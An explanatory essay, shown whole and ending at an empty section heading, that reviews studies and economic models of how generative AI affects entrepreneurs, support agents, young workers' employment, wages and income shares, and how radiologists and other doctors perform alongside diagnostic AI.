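AI advice does not always narrow the gap between weak and strong performers. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to internet cafés. A randomly chosen half could consult an AI adviser over WhatsApp. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and usually answered a question with three to five suggestions. The other half received standard business guides, which only one owner later mentioned.

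On average the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median gained about 15%, while the rest lost about 8%. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10%. The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain, which could still be due to chance.

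The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues trained a model to predict an owner's group from their messages, and it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The average owner received about two dozen suggestions, and the groups differed in which ones they carried out. When asked what they had changed, about 51% of weaker owners with the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 39% of those without it. These are generic measures that cost money and only pay off if sales rise enough. The stronger owners more often found something that suited their business, such as another source of power for blackouts, or gaming equipment to rent out in an internet café. Otis and colleagues came up with this explanation after seeing the results, so it is less certain than the results.

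The two jobs required very different kinds of judgement. A support agent only has to decide whether to send a suggested reply, which is based on conversations that went well at the same company. The agent sees within minutes how the customer reacts, and loses one chat at worst. A Kenyan shopkeeper has to choose among two dozen plausible ideas from a system that has no information about the shop except what the shopkeeper has typed. It may take months to find out whether a price cut worked, and even then something else may have caused the change in sales. Making many attempts helps less when nobody can recognize the successful one. GPT-4 could give every owner ideas, but the owners had to choose between them, and the better owners were better at choosing.

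The studies also used different comparison groups. The Kenyan high performers were the upper half of a group in which only one owner in twenty made more than about $340 a month, so the experiment doesn't show what GPT-4 would do for a top entrepreneur. The two findings are compatible, and economic models can account for both.

Human coaches might help the weaker owners. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence coaches can make up for missing expertise. He estimates that the adviser costs a few dollars per owner to run, which leaves plenty of money for a coach.

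### From advising agents to hiring fewer of them

If agents resolve 15% more problems per hour and the number of problems stays the same, a company needs only 87% (1/1.15) of the hours it needed before. Industry estimates suggest that 60% of contact-centre agents leave every year, so a company could shrink its staff by 13% in about three months without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those who leave. But cheaper support might lead companies to offer more of it, and beginners who become useful in two months are more attractive to hire. *Generative AI at Work* has no data on wages or hiring, so it can't show which effect is larger.

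A company can also let the AI answer customers directly. The 2020 tool was not good enough for this. It made no suggestion in 30 to 40% of chats, and agents followed only 38% of the suggestions it made. But at Taobao, the Alibaba shopping site where Ni and colleagues ran their experiment, every customer already talked to a chatbot first, and human agents handled only the cases it couldn't resolve.

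The best-known evidence on jobs comes from another study with the same first author. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, supplied by the payroll company ADP. They divided occupations into five groups according to how much of the work language models could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. (The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13% decline, but it used a different method.)

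Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%. Companies hired fewer young workers, as one would expect if they were not replacing everyone who left. Young workers did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. Base pay hardly changed.

Customer service representatives are one of the largest occupations in the most exposed group, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues name customer support among the fields where early-career employment has fallen substantially. The 19% figure also covers accountants, software developers and many others, so it is not an estimate for support alone.

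How people use AI also seems to matter. The payroll study classified occupations using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to the AI, but did not clearly fall in those where users mostly work through tasks with it. In the more recent records, customer service is one of the occupations where users hand over the most.

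### Did AI cause the decline?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it did, and discuss several critics. Frank and co-authors found that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. This is partly because these jobs had boomed during the pandemic. Among young workers, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The end of the boom can account for the first 13 points of that fall, but not the other 17.

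Other critics blame interest rates, which started to rise a few months before ChatGPT came out. The payroll data don't support this very well. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates leaves the gap almost unchanged, and the gap kept growing after rates came down. Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work explains much of the pattern, because companies are less willing to hire beginners they can't train in person. Accounting for remote work made the link with AI much weaker in their data but not in the payroll data, and nobody has fully explained the disagreement.

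Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations fell from 18 points to 9. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But AI may also be best at what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

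The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. A gap of 2 points could be due to chance. The two sources agree on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration. It seems fairly safe to conclude that young people are having more trouble getting office jobs that AI can do, but not that AI is the main reason or that the 19% applies to the whole economy.

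Beginners gained the most from AI in the support study, but AI could also be a large part of the reason fewer of them are being hired. AI that supplies what beginners lack makes them more productive once they have a job, but it also gives an employer less reason to hire them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from books and complements knowledge that comes only with practice. But the support tool shows that practice gives workers only limited protection. It learned experienced agents' unwritten habits because their employer had a transcript of every chat. Experience that leaves no such record, like a nurse's or an electrician's, is harder for AI to learn from.

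### What this level of AI can do, and what it leaves to people

AI at about the level of a good support agent is most useful for handling large numbers of requests. During the experiment, Taobao customers asked for help with orders about 400,000 times a day, mostly about problems such as refunds and late deliveries, and a company doesn't need an exceptional agent for each one. AI also makes service more consistent. In the American company's chats, the agents' English became clearer and more natural, especially in the Philippines. Customers were politer and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer new agents quit. New agents using the tool became as skilled in two months as they previously had in most of a year.

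People still have to handle problems with few past examples, such as a fault in a product released last week, and help customers when the usual answer has failed. In more open-ended work, such as running a business, they also have to judge which advice is worth following. These tasks don't always need a top performer, but they do need someone with knowledge the tool lacks.

The tool also depends on the best agents for new material, and they have little reason to provide it. The company paid bonuses for speed and resolved chats, but not for writing answers that thousands of colleagues would later use. As top agents copy more suggestions, they write fewer original replies for the next version to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that the tool was getting worse, but they could follow agents for only about five months after the agents got it. If companies keep hiring fewer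 beginners, any resulting shortage of experienced agents would take years to appear.

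## Who gains at each level, in two economic models

In the support study, AI helped beginners the most, yet payroll records show companies hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can do. Both can be true if AI's effect depends on its role in a company. Ide and Talamàs (2025) modeled these roles in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* to work out whose pay rises and whose falls.

### Workers and solvers

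In the model, each job comes with a problem, and each person has a knowledge level z between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems they can solve. A job produces one unit of output if its problem is solved and nothing otherwise. Someone who is stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person for help, but each request takes a fraction h of a unit of the helper's time, whether or not the helper knows the answer.

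Companies therefore make less knowledgeable people "workers", who take on the jobs, and more knowledgeable people "solvers", who only see the problems that workers couldn't handle. A worker with knowledge z asks for help with a share 1 − z of problems, so one solver can support

n(z) = 1 / (h(1 − z))

workers. If h is 0.5, a solver can support two workers who know nothing, or five workers at 0.6. The best solvers work with the best workers, because these ask less often and the solver's knowledge then reaches more jobs.

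Suppose h is 0.5 and people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without AI, everyone below about 0.76 is a worker and the rest are solvers. The most knowledgeable person earns 1.58, even though nobody working alone can produce more than 1.

### Bringing in AI

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents that all have the same knowledge, zAI. Each agent uses one unit of compute, the computing power that runs AI. Autonomous agents can do jobs themselves or help others with theirs, while non-autonomous agents can only help. There are more agents than people have time to work with, and more jobs than people and agents together can do, so some autonomous agents have to work alone. Each of these produces zAI on average, and competition sets the price of renting any agent at that amount.

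An expert at 0.95 can now direct AI workers. If the AI is at 0.5, the expert can support four agents, which produce 0.95 each with the expert's help, or 3.8 in total. Renting them costs 4 × 0.5 = 2, which leaves 1.8 for the expert. In general, directing AI pays

(z − zAI) / (h(1 − zAI))

If the AI is at 0.9, the expert can support twenty agents. They produce 19 and cost 18, which leaves only 1.0.

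AI can also be the helper. Five workers at 0.6 keep one agent at 0.9 busy, and together they produce 4.5. The agent costs 0.9, so each worker earns 3.6/5 = 0.72. In general, a worker helped by autonomous AI earns

zAI(1 − h(1 − z))

These sums apply only if the person works with AI. In the whole model, people can also work with each other, and everyone chooses whatever pays best. Solving it for the same example gives the following pay.

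| Person's knowledge | Before AI | Autonomous AI at 0.5 | Autonomous AI at 0.9 | Advice-only AI at 0.5 | Advice-only AI at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 1.31 | 1.80 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.17 |
| Average of everyone | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

### Autonomous AI at the level of a worker or a solver

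Ide and Talamàs call an AI basic if it knows as much as someone who was a worker before AI, and advanced if it knows as much as someone who was a solver. In the example, the AI at 0.5 is basic and the one at 0.9 is advanced.

Basic autonomous AI competes with workers. The best solvers stop helping people and direct AI agents instead, so the remaining human workers have to get help from less knowledgeable solvers. Some of these solvers are former workers, including the person at 0.6, whose pay falls from 0.69 to 0.62 despite the promotion. Only people above about 0.65 gain.

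Advanced autonomous AI moves people the other way. It helps the least knowledgeable workers, and the weakest former solvers return to routine jobs. In the example, everyone below about 0.76 or above about 0.97 gains, and those in between lose. The expert at 0.95 would earn only 1.0 by directing AI, so the expert keeps helping people for 1.15, down from 1.31.

The person at 0.6 gains only a little from the better AI, earning 0.72 compared with 0.69 before AI. Their earlier pay was already above the 0.6 they could produce alone because they had a human solver's help.

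Several of these results hold however knowledge is distributed, provided helping takes so little time that nobody works alone before AI (h below 0.75 in the example). Someone exactly at the AI's level always loses, because an employer can rent an equally knowledgeable AI agent for zAI. The least knowledgeable people gain only if the AI is good enough (above about 0.71 in the example). The most knowledgeable gain as long as the AI still fails at something they can do. In the table they earn 2.00 with either AI. A better AI fails less often, so the top person can help more agents but adds less to each, and the two effects cancel exactly.

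In the model, the best person therefore keeps their gains until AI matches their ability, then loses them all at once and without warning. At zAI = 1, the AI can solve everything that person can, so they have nothing left to correct. An employer can rent the same ability for 1, so the best person's pay drops from 2 to 1, well below the 1.58 they earned before AI.

### AI that can only advise

Autonomy matters as much as ability in this model. When AI can only give advice, some compute sits idle once everyone who wants advice has it, so the price of compute falls to zero. A worker who takes the AI's advice therefore keeps the entire benefit and earns zAI. With advice-only AI at 0.9, everyone below about 0.82 earns 0.90, regardless of how much they know. Experts lose because they now compete with free advice from AI.

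Ide and Talamàs prove that this pattern is general. The least knowledgeable people do best with advice-only AI, while the most knowledgeable do better with autonomous AI, which also leads to higher total output. They describe this as a trade-off between output and equality.

In the table, when the AI is at 0.5, people earn slightly more from work on average if it is autonomous than if it can only advise. When the AI is at 0.9, they earn 0.72 on average if it is autonomous and 0.91 if it can only advise. Autonomous AI still produces more in total, but the additional output goes to the owners of compute. In this economy, a rule limiting a very able AI to advising would raise most workers' incomes while reducing total output.

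### Firms, and some evidence

A 2024 draft of the same paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024), also covers firm size. In an imaginary country of 100 million people, with the same h and spread of knowledge as above, there are 23.6 million firms before AI. Basic AI at 0.425 raises the number to 46.7 million, and the new firms are smaller and less productive than the old ones. Advanced AI at 0.85 raises it to only 29.3 million and makes the largest firms larger. The largest have one human solver and about 13 AI agents, whereas the largest human team before AI had about eight workers.

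The same AI could also have opposite effects in different countries. Where people know more or communicate more easily, it takes more knowledge to become a solver, so an AI that is basic in a rich country may be advanced in a poor one. This assumes teams do not cross borders.

The evidence for these predictions is suggestive at best, and Ide and Talamàs themselves call it anecdotal. They cite research on investment banks, where junior analysts lost contact with senior partners as AI took over tasks the analysts had once helped with. This fits the prediction that basic AI draws the best solvers away from human workers. They also cite a 2022 survey in which lawyers said that AI let their junior colleagues do more complex work. But AI could do far less in 2022, and Litera, the company that ran the survey, sells legal technology.

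The model explains the puzzle about beginners. The support tool could only advise, which in the model favours the least knowledgeable. After ChatGPT came out, companies advertised fewer junior office jobs and more executive ones, which is the effect basic autonomous AI has in the model. The Kenyan experiment fits less well, because its advice helped the stronger business owners. In the model, workers who receive the right answer always recognize it and carry it out. The model could produce the Kenyan result only if some advice were bad and less able people were worse at rejecting it.

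### Routine workers and geniuses

Ide and Talamàs treat a top performer as someone who has more of the same kind of knowledge. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) instead assumes that geniuses work differently. Routine workers draw inferences from existing knowledge, while geniuses create new knowledge to answer the question in front of them. The paper's example is the mathematician John von Neumann and a well-known puzzle about how far a fly travels between two approaching bicycles. The puzzle has a shortcut, but von Neumann is said to have summed the infinite series just as fast.

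In the model, questions lie along a line from 0 to 1, and only the answer to the question in the middle is known. A question at distance d from it is harder for everyone, but not in the same way. A routine worker's answer is worth

1 − d/q

up to distance q, beyond which guessing is worse than not answering. A genius always finds the right answer, but the effort grows with the square of the distance, so the answer is worth

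1 − ηd²

after subtracting its cost. The number η measures how hard it is to create new knowledge. AI geniuses have a number of their own, ηAI, which Agrawal and colleagues assume is at least as high as the human η. Their AI is therefore never better than the best people.

The table shows the value of an answer when q = 0.25, η = 1 and ηAI = 2.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius |
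|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Before AI, human geniuses are scarce, so a manager has to decide which questions are worth their time. In this example, the best ones to assign them are at about 0.25, just out of reach of routine workers. Nearer questions already have decent answers, and more distant ones take more effort. Similarly, a medical specialist might see the cases that are slightly too hard for a resident rather than the most mysterious ones.

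Then AI geniuses arrive in unlimited supply. In the short run, contracts and habits keep routine workers on their old questions, and the manager only reassigns the geniuses. What matters now is how much better a human genius is than an AI one, which is

(ηAI − η)d²

This gap grows with distance, from 0.01 at distance 0.1 to 0.25 at distance 0.5. The manager therefore moves human geniuses to the most distant questions, where their advantage over AI is largest, even though their answers are worth less there than anywhere else. AI gets the rest, including many questions that nobody used to answer.

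In the long run, the manager also reconsiders the routine work. AI replaces all routine workers if ηAI is no more than 1/q². In the example this limit is 16, so an AI genius could face costs sixteen times as high as a human genius's and still replace them all. Agrawal and colleagues write that this may happen as AI approaches human genius, but under their formula much weaker AI is enough.

AI displaces routine workers so easily partly because AI geniuses are free to use in the model. The manager accounts for the effort of creating knowledge, but the model leaves out compute costs and people's wages. If running an AI genius cost 0.5 per question, routine workers would keep the questions nearest to the known answer, as long as their wages were low enough.

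Another simplification is that answers disappear after use. In reality, people can keep a new answer and build on it, which makes related questions routine. Von Neumann's successors could use his results without having his ability. A large supply of genius-level AI might therefore create new routine work as well as take over existing routine work, though AI could presumably do much of the new work too.

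### Garicano's comment: what is scarce?

Luis Garicano, the economist who first developed the model of workers and solvers, wrote the published comment on *Genius on Demand*. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) argues that whether AI is cheaper than a person is only part of the problem. Once AI is plentiful, income goes to whoever owns what is still scarce, so one also has to identify what that is. He distinguishes three cases.

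| Situation | Who earns the income |
|---|---|
| More jobs than compute can handle | Owners of compute, and people, who save compute |
| More autonomous AI than jobs | Owners of the jobs, and the few people who know more than the AI |
| More AI than jobs, but every job needs a person | People |

In the second case, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. Some compute is idle, so compute earns nothing and even the owners of data centres do badly. The gains go to those who control the opportunities to use AI, which in practice might mean companies with customers, licences or exclusive data. In the third case, pay becomes more equal, because deep knowledge adds little when everyone has a very able adviser. Garicano gives radiology as an example, since a person still has to take part in each patient's case.

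Jobs need not stay scarce, because companies can create more of them. Garicano supposes that it costs C to turn a messy need into a task that AI can attempt, which includes specifying the task, supplying the data and checking the result. If C is below zAI, companies keep creating tasks until compute is scarce again, and its price is

r = zAI − C

Garicano correctly concludes that wages then stay positive, but they can be very low. A worker helped by AI earns r(1 − h(1 − z)), where r is the price of compute, so pay falls in proportion to that price. If AI's ability is 0.9, the worker's is 0.6 and h is 0.5, the worker earns 0.72 when new tasks cost nothing to create, 0.48 when they cost 0.3, and 0.08 when they cost 0.8. Making tasks cheaper to specify and check therefore makes AI more useful and, in this model, also raises wages.

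### Pay when AI is better than everyone

Neither model properly covers AI that exceeds all people. The first caps knowledge at 1, the level of the best person. In the second, Agrawal and colleagues rule it out by assumption. If ηAI fell below η, the gap between human and AI geniuses would change sign, and people would be furthest behind on the most distant questions. The advice to move to the frontier would then be wrong, because human geniuses would lose least by staying close to what is already known, where the gap is almost zero. This may already describe mathematics better than the original assumption does.

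Being worse than AI at everything does not by itself make a person unemployable. If compute is scarce, it is wasteful to use it on jobs that people can do, and people can specialize in whatever they are least bad at compared with AI. But AI still limits what they can earn. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes k units of compute at price r, no employer has a reason to pay more than

wage ≤ r × k

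for that hour. If the compute needed to do an hour of a lawyer's work costs two dollars, the lawyer can earn at most two dollars an hour from that work. Better software lowers k and cheaper chips lower r, so the limit can fall below what a person needs to live on. It does not apply where AI can't do the job, for example because it needs hands or because customers want a person. Wages there depend on how much people want the service and how many displaced workers compete to provide it.

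In the first model, owners of compute can receive most of the income. With autonomous AI at 0.9 and ten agents for every person, the agents' owners receive 10 × 0.9 = 9 per person, while the average person earns 0.72 from work, so about 93% of all income goes to compute. As more agents are added, wages stop growing but do not fall, while the income from compute rises with each agent.

This requires autonomous AI, many agents per person, and still more jobs than the agents can do. If the jobs run out, the owners of the jobs get the income instead. If the AI can only advise, or the law requires a person in every job, the income goes to people. So the step from expert to superhuman AI doesn't by itself determine who gains from it.

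### Three scenarios for 2030

The models so far compare finished states and give no dates. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the next few years. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September 2026. The paper separates American workers in cognitive occupations, such as managers, engineers and clerks, from everyone else. Cognitive occupations make up 62% of employment and are the only ones AI affects in the model.

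| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that which AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

The first three rows are assumptions, and the last is a result. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI, and the median answers were close to the substantial scenario.

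In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15% a year by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34% higher. Electricians and care workers gain because a richer economy needs more of their work and AI can't do it, so the supply of their labor limits output.

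In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Workers as a group therefore receive almost the same income as they would have without AI (1.32 × 45/60 = 0.99 times as much), while owners of capital receive about 80% more.

How much workers gain depends heavily on how quickly companies can build more capital, such as data centres. In the substantial scenario, average wages would be about 5.5% higher than without AI if capital could expand without limit at an unchanged return. With the slower expansion that Korinek and colleagues assume, capital becomes scarce, its owners earn more, and wages are only 1.9% higher. Workers should eventually receive the larger gain, but only if some tasks still require people.

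Even in the extreme scenario, AI does not exceed everyone. By 2030, it does almost half of today's cognitive work and no physical work, because robots do not improve in the model. Research speeds up so little that the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI, partly because a bigger research budget takes decades to have its full effect. AI research that makes AI itself better is included only through the model's assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues say that their estimate of AI's effect on research is probably too low. The scenarios can't show whether AI favours typical or top performers, because everyone in an occupation group earns the same wage.

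### How well the assumptions hold

Ide and Talamàs call compute abundant when there are more AI agents than people can work with, but fewer than there are jobs. The first condition is easy to meet. In the example with AI at 0.9, a little over two agents per person are enough, and Ide and Talamàs cite an estimate that AI already works 10 to 100 times as fast as people. The second condition is much less certain, especially in work where demand is limited. For example, a company can't use AI to answer more customer requests than it receives. The condition is more plausible in science or medicine, where there is no obvious end to the problems worth solving.

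The assumption of a single scale of knowledge is harder to defend. It means that a person at 0.6 can never correct an AI at 0.9, because the AI can solve everything the person can. This is unrealistic because AI's abilities are uneven. Suppose instead that the person can solve 60% of the problems on which the AI fails, the same share as for other problems. With this person's help, twenty agents would produce 0.96 each, or 19.2 in total. After paying 18 in rent, the person would earn 1.2 instead of 0.72. Directing AI would then pay z/h whatever the AI's level, so even a typical performer could keep earning a good living by correcting a nearly perfect AI.

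Real jobs are probably somewhere between these extremes. Chess at ordinary time limits ended up close to the single-scale case. In jobs that depend on knowledge of a particular client or building, people's knowledge should overlap less with the AI's. Both calculations assume that an agent detects its own failures and asks for help. If it doesn't, the person has to check every job instead of one in ten, and can supervise far fewer agents.

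The third assumption is that AI suppliers compete. In the model, every company can rent the same AI for the price of the compute, and whoever developed the AI earns nothing from it. Ide and Talamàs support this with a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which most large companies said they were designing their software to make it easy to switch between AI models. Easy switching keeps prices down if several suppliers are about equally good. But a supplier with a clear lead could charge more than the price of the compute, which would shrink the gains in the table. The person at 0.6 earns 0.90 with free advice from an AI at 0.9, compared with 0.69 before AI. A sole supplier could charge almost 0.21 for that advice, and the person would still gain by buying it.

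## Medical diagnosis, where AI equals or passes the doctor who checks it

In the economic models, people who direct AI correct its mistakes and never change its right answers to wrong ones. Real reviewers correct mistakes but also introduce them. Medicine is a good place to study this because doctors usually have the final say over an AI's suggestions, even where the AI is more accurate.

### Radiologists and an AI better than most of them

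*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. For each patient, they estimated the probability of several findings and said whether each finding needed treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the area around it.

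Every radiologist saw the X-ray and, depending on the round, the patient's clinical history, the AI's probability for each finding, both, or neither. Most radiologists assessed 15 patients under each of these four conditions. A group of 33 assessed the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. Another 35 assessed 50 patients without AI and then again with it. These repeat readings let Agarwal and colleagues see how the AI changed a radiologist's assessment of the same patient.

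The AI was CheXpert, an academic program from 2019 that looked only at the image. It scored 0.85 on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfectly separating patients with and without a finding), better than 78% of the radiologists. The experiment is still useful because CheXpert outperformed most of its users, though a 2019 program doesn't show what AI can do now.

The radiologists moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate and took 4% longer. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that a finding was absent and did harm when they were uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

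Extra information shouldn't make a careful reasoner less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have been using it badly. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how they combined the AI's prediction with their own reading:

log(odds with AI) = b × (evidence from AI) + d × log(odds without AI)

Someone who weighed both correctly would have b = d = 1. The radiologists had a d of 0.88 but a b of only 0.26, so an AI prediction that, taken at face value, should have multiplied their estimated odds of disease by 10 raised them only about 1.8 times (10^0.26). By itself, giving the AI too little weight would only have wasted part of its help.

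The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as an independent second opinion, although it was based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, a radiologist notices a suspicious shadow, and the AI gives a probability of 30%. Since 30% is well above 10%, the radiologist takes it as confirmation and becomes more confident. But if the AI usually gives 60% for shadows that suspicious, 30% should make the radiologist less confident. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this mistake pushed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and in those cases seeing the AI's prediction made them less accurate.

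The radiologists' estimates did contain information that the AI's lacked. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's unaided estimate with the AI's scored 0.88, better than 86% of radiologists. So the doctors contributed valuable information, but were less valuable for combining it with the AI's.

The experiment couldn't have shown that AI is better than the best specialists, because Agarwal and colleagues defined the right answer as the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. An AI that saw something all five had missed would have lost marks for it.

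### Why a reviewer can make a good AI worse

The radiologists fit a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in medicine and many other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

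The result depended heavily on which one that was. When the human was better, the combination beat both by 0.46 SD. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 SD. One group of researchers found both results using the same set-up and equally accurate AI for two different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
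| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The person made the final decision in over 95% of the combinations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI. That is probably part of the explanation, but simple arithmetic would produce much the same pattern even if reviewers' judgement never changed.

Take a reviewer who corrects half of the AI's wrong answers and spoils a tenth of its right ones. Out of 100 cases:

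| AI gets right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15 | 7 | 78 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| 90 | 5 | 9 | 86 |
| 98 | 1 | 9.8 | 89.2 |

At 90% accuracy, the reviewer overrides nine correct answers for every five wrong ones. The reviewer is no worse than before, but there are now fewer mistakes to find and more right answers to spoil. In general, if the AI is right with probability a, and the reviewer corrects a share c of wrong answers and spoils a share s of right ones, review helps only if

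c/s > a/(1 − a)

For this reviewer, c/s is 5, so review stops helping once the AI is right about 83% of the time. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the reviewer must be at least 49 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one for review not to lower accuracy. The table also shows why hospitals may not notice the problem. The reviewed results keep improving as the AI does, so hospitals would see the loss only by comparing those results with the AI's own.

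*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. If people ignore the overlap between their own information and the AI's, the AI does better alone once its ability passes a certain level. That level is somewhat above the person's own ability when the overlap is moderate, and equal to it when the overlap is severe. Someone who allowed for the overlap correctly would always add something.

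Reviewers might therefore do better if they learned when to trust the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) objects that many of the experiments behind the average gave people no chance to learn this. The radiologists had seen only fifty examples of CheXpert's output before they began. Their results give the objection some support, because those who judged their own accuracy well gained more from the AI. Experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who gained, so a hospital can't use the pattern across experiments to choose which of its doctors to keep as reviewers.

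The problem remains with better AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect experiments with generative AI, which gave 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 SD. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 SD worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task.

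### Test cases and real patients

Since 2024, researchers have compared doctors with language models, which can read a patient's history as well as suggest diagnoses. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, collects the main results, including these:

| Test | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 6 written cases (GPT-4, 2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
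| Treatment decisions, 5 written cases (GPT-4, 2025) | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| Hard published cases, 302 in total (Google model, 2025) | 44% | 52% | 59% |
| Records of 76 emergency patients (o1, 2026) | 55% | Not tested | 67% |

In all three tests that included doctors using AI, those doctors did better than doctors alone but no better than the AI alone. Less skilled reviewers can gain far more. In the randomized trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students found the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time with AI and 32.4% without it. On one of the cases, 85% of students with AI and none without it got the diagnosis right.

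The doctors in the table worked in internal medicine, emergency medicine or primary care. They were typical or somewhat better performers, not leading specialists in the diseases concerned. The most striking recent result, from Microsoft's MAI-DxO, also comes from a comparison with such doctors. MAI-DxO chooses questions and tests one at a time, as a doctor would. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, October 2026) reported that it solved 83.2% of very hard cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. On emergency cases the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The physicians could use textbooks and the internet, according to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). But in practice a generalist would send many of the hard cases to a specialist, so beating a generalist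 who works alone doesn't show that AI has passed the best doctors.

There is less evidence from patient care, and the results are less dramatic. In 2025, 100 patients at a Boston clinic typed their symptoms into Google's AMIE system a few days before seeing a doctor. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy et al., 2026) reports that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Evaluators who did not know which lists came from AMIE rated them about as good as the doctors', but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors could see AMIE's list before they saw the patient, which may have influenced their own. A physician also watched every chat live and never had to stop one, which is reassuring, but this kind of supervision saves no labour.

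The largest trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured outcomes for 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan facilities, where some clinical officers (health workers who treat patients but are not physicians) had help from a language model. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Failures were so rare in both groups that even a much better diagnostician would have had little room to reduce them.

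Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, urges caution for a related reason. Doctors have long judged the quality of care by its structure and process as well as its outcomes, and they have learned from decades of quality improvement not to assume that one follows from another. The test cases show convincingly that AI can reason about a well-described patient better than a typical doctor, but not how much healthier patients would be as a result.

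### Four ways to divide the work

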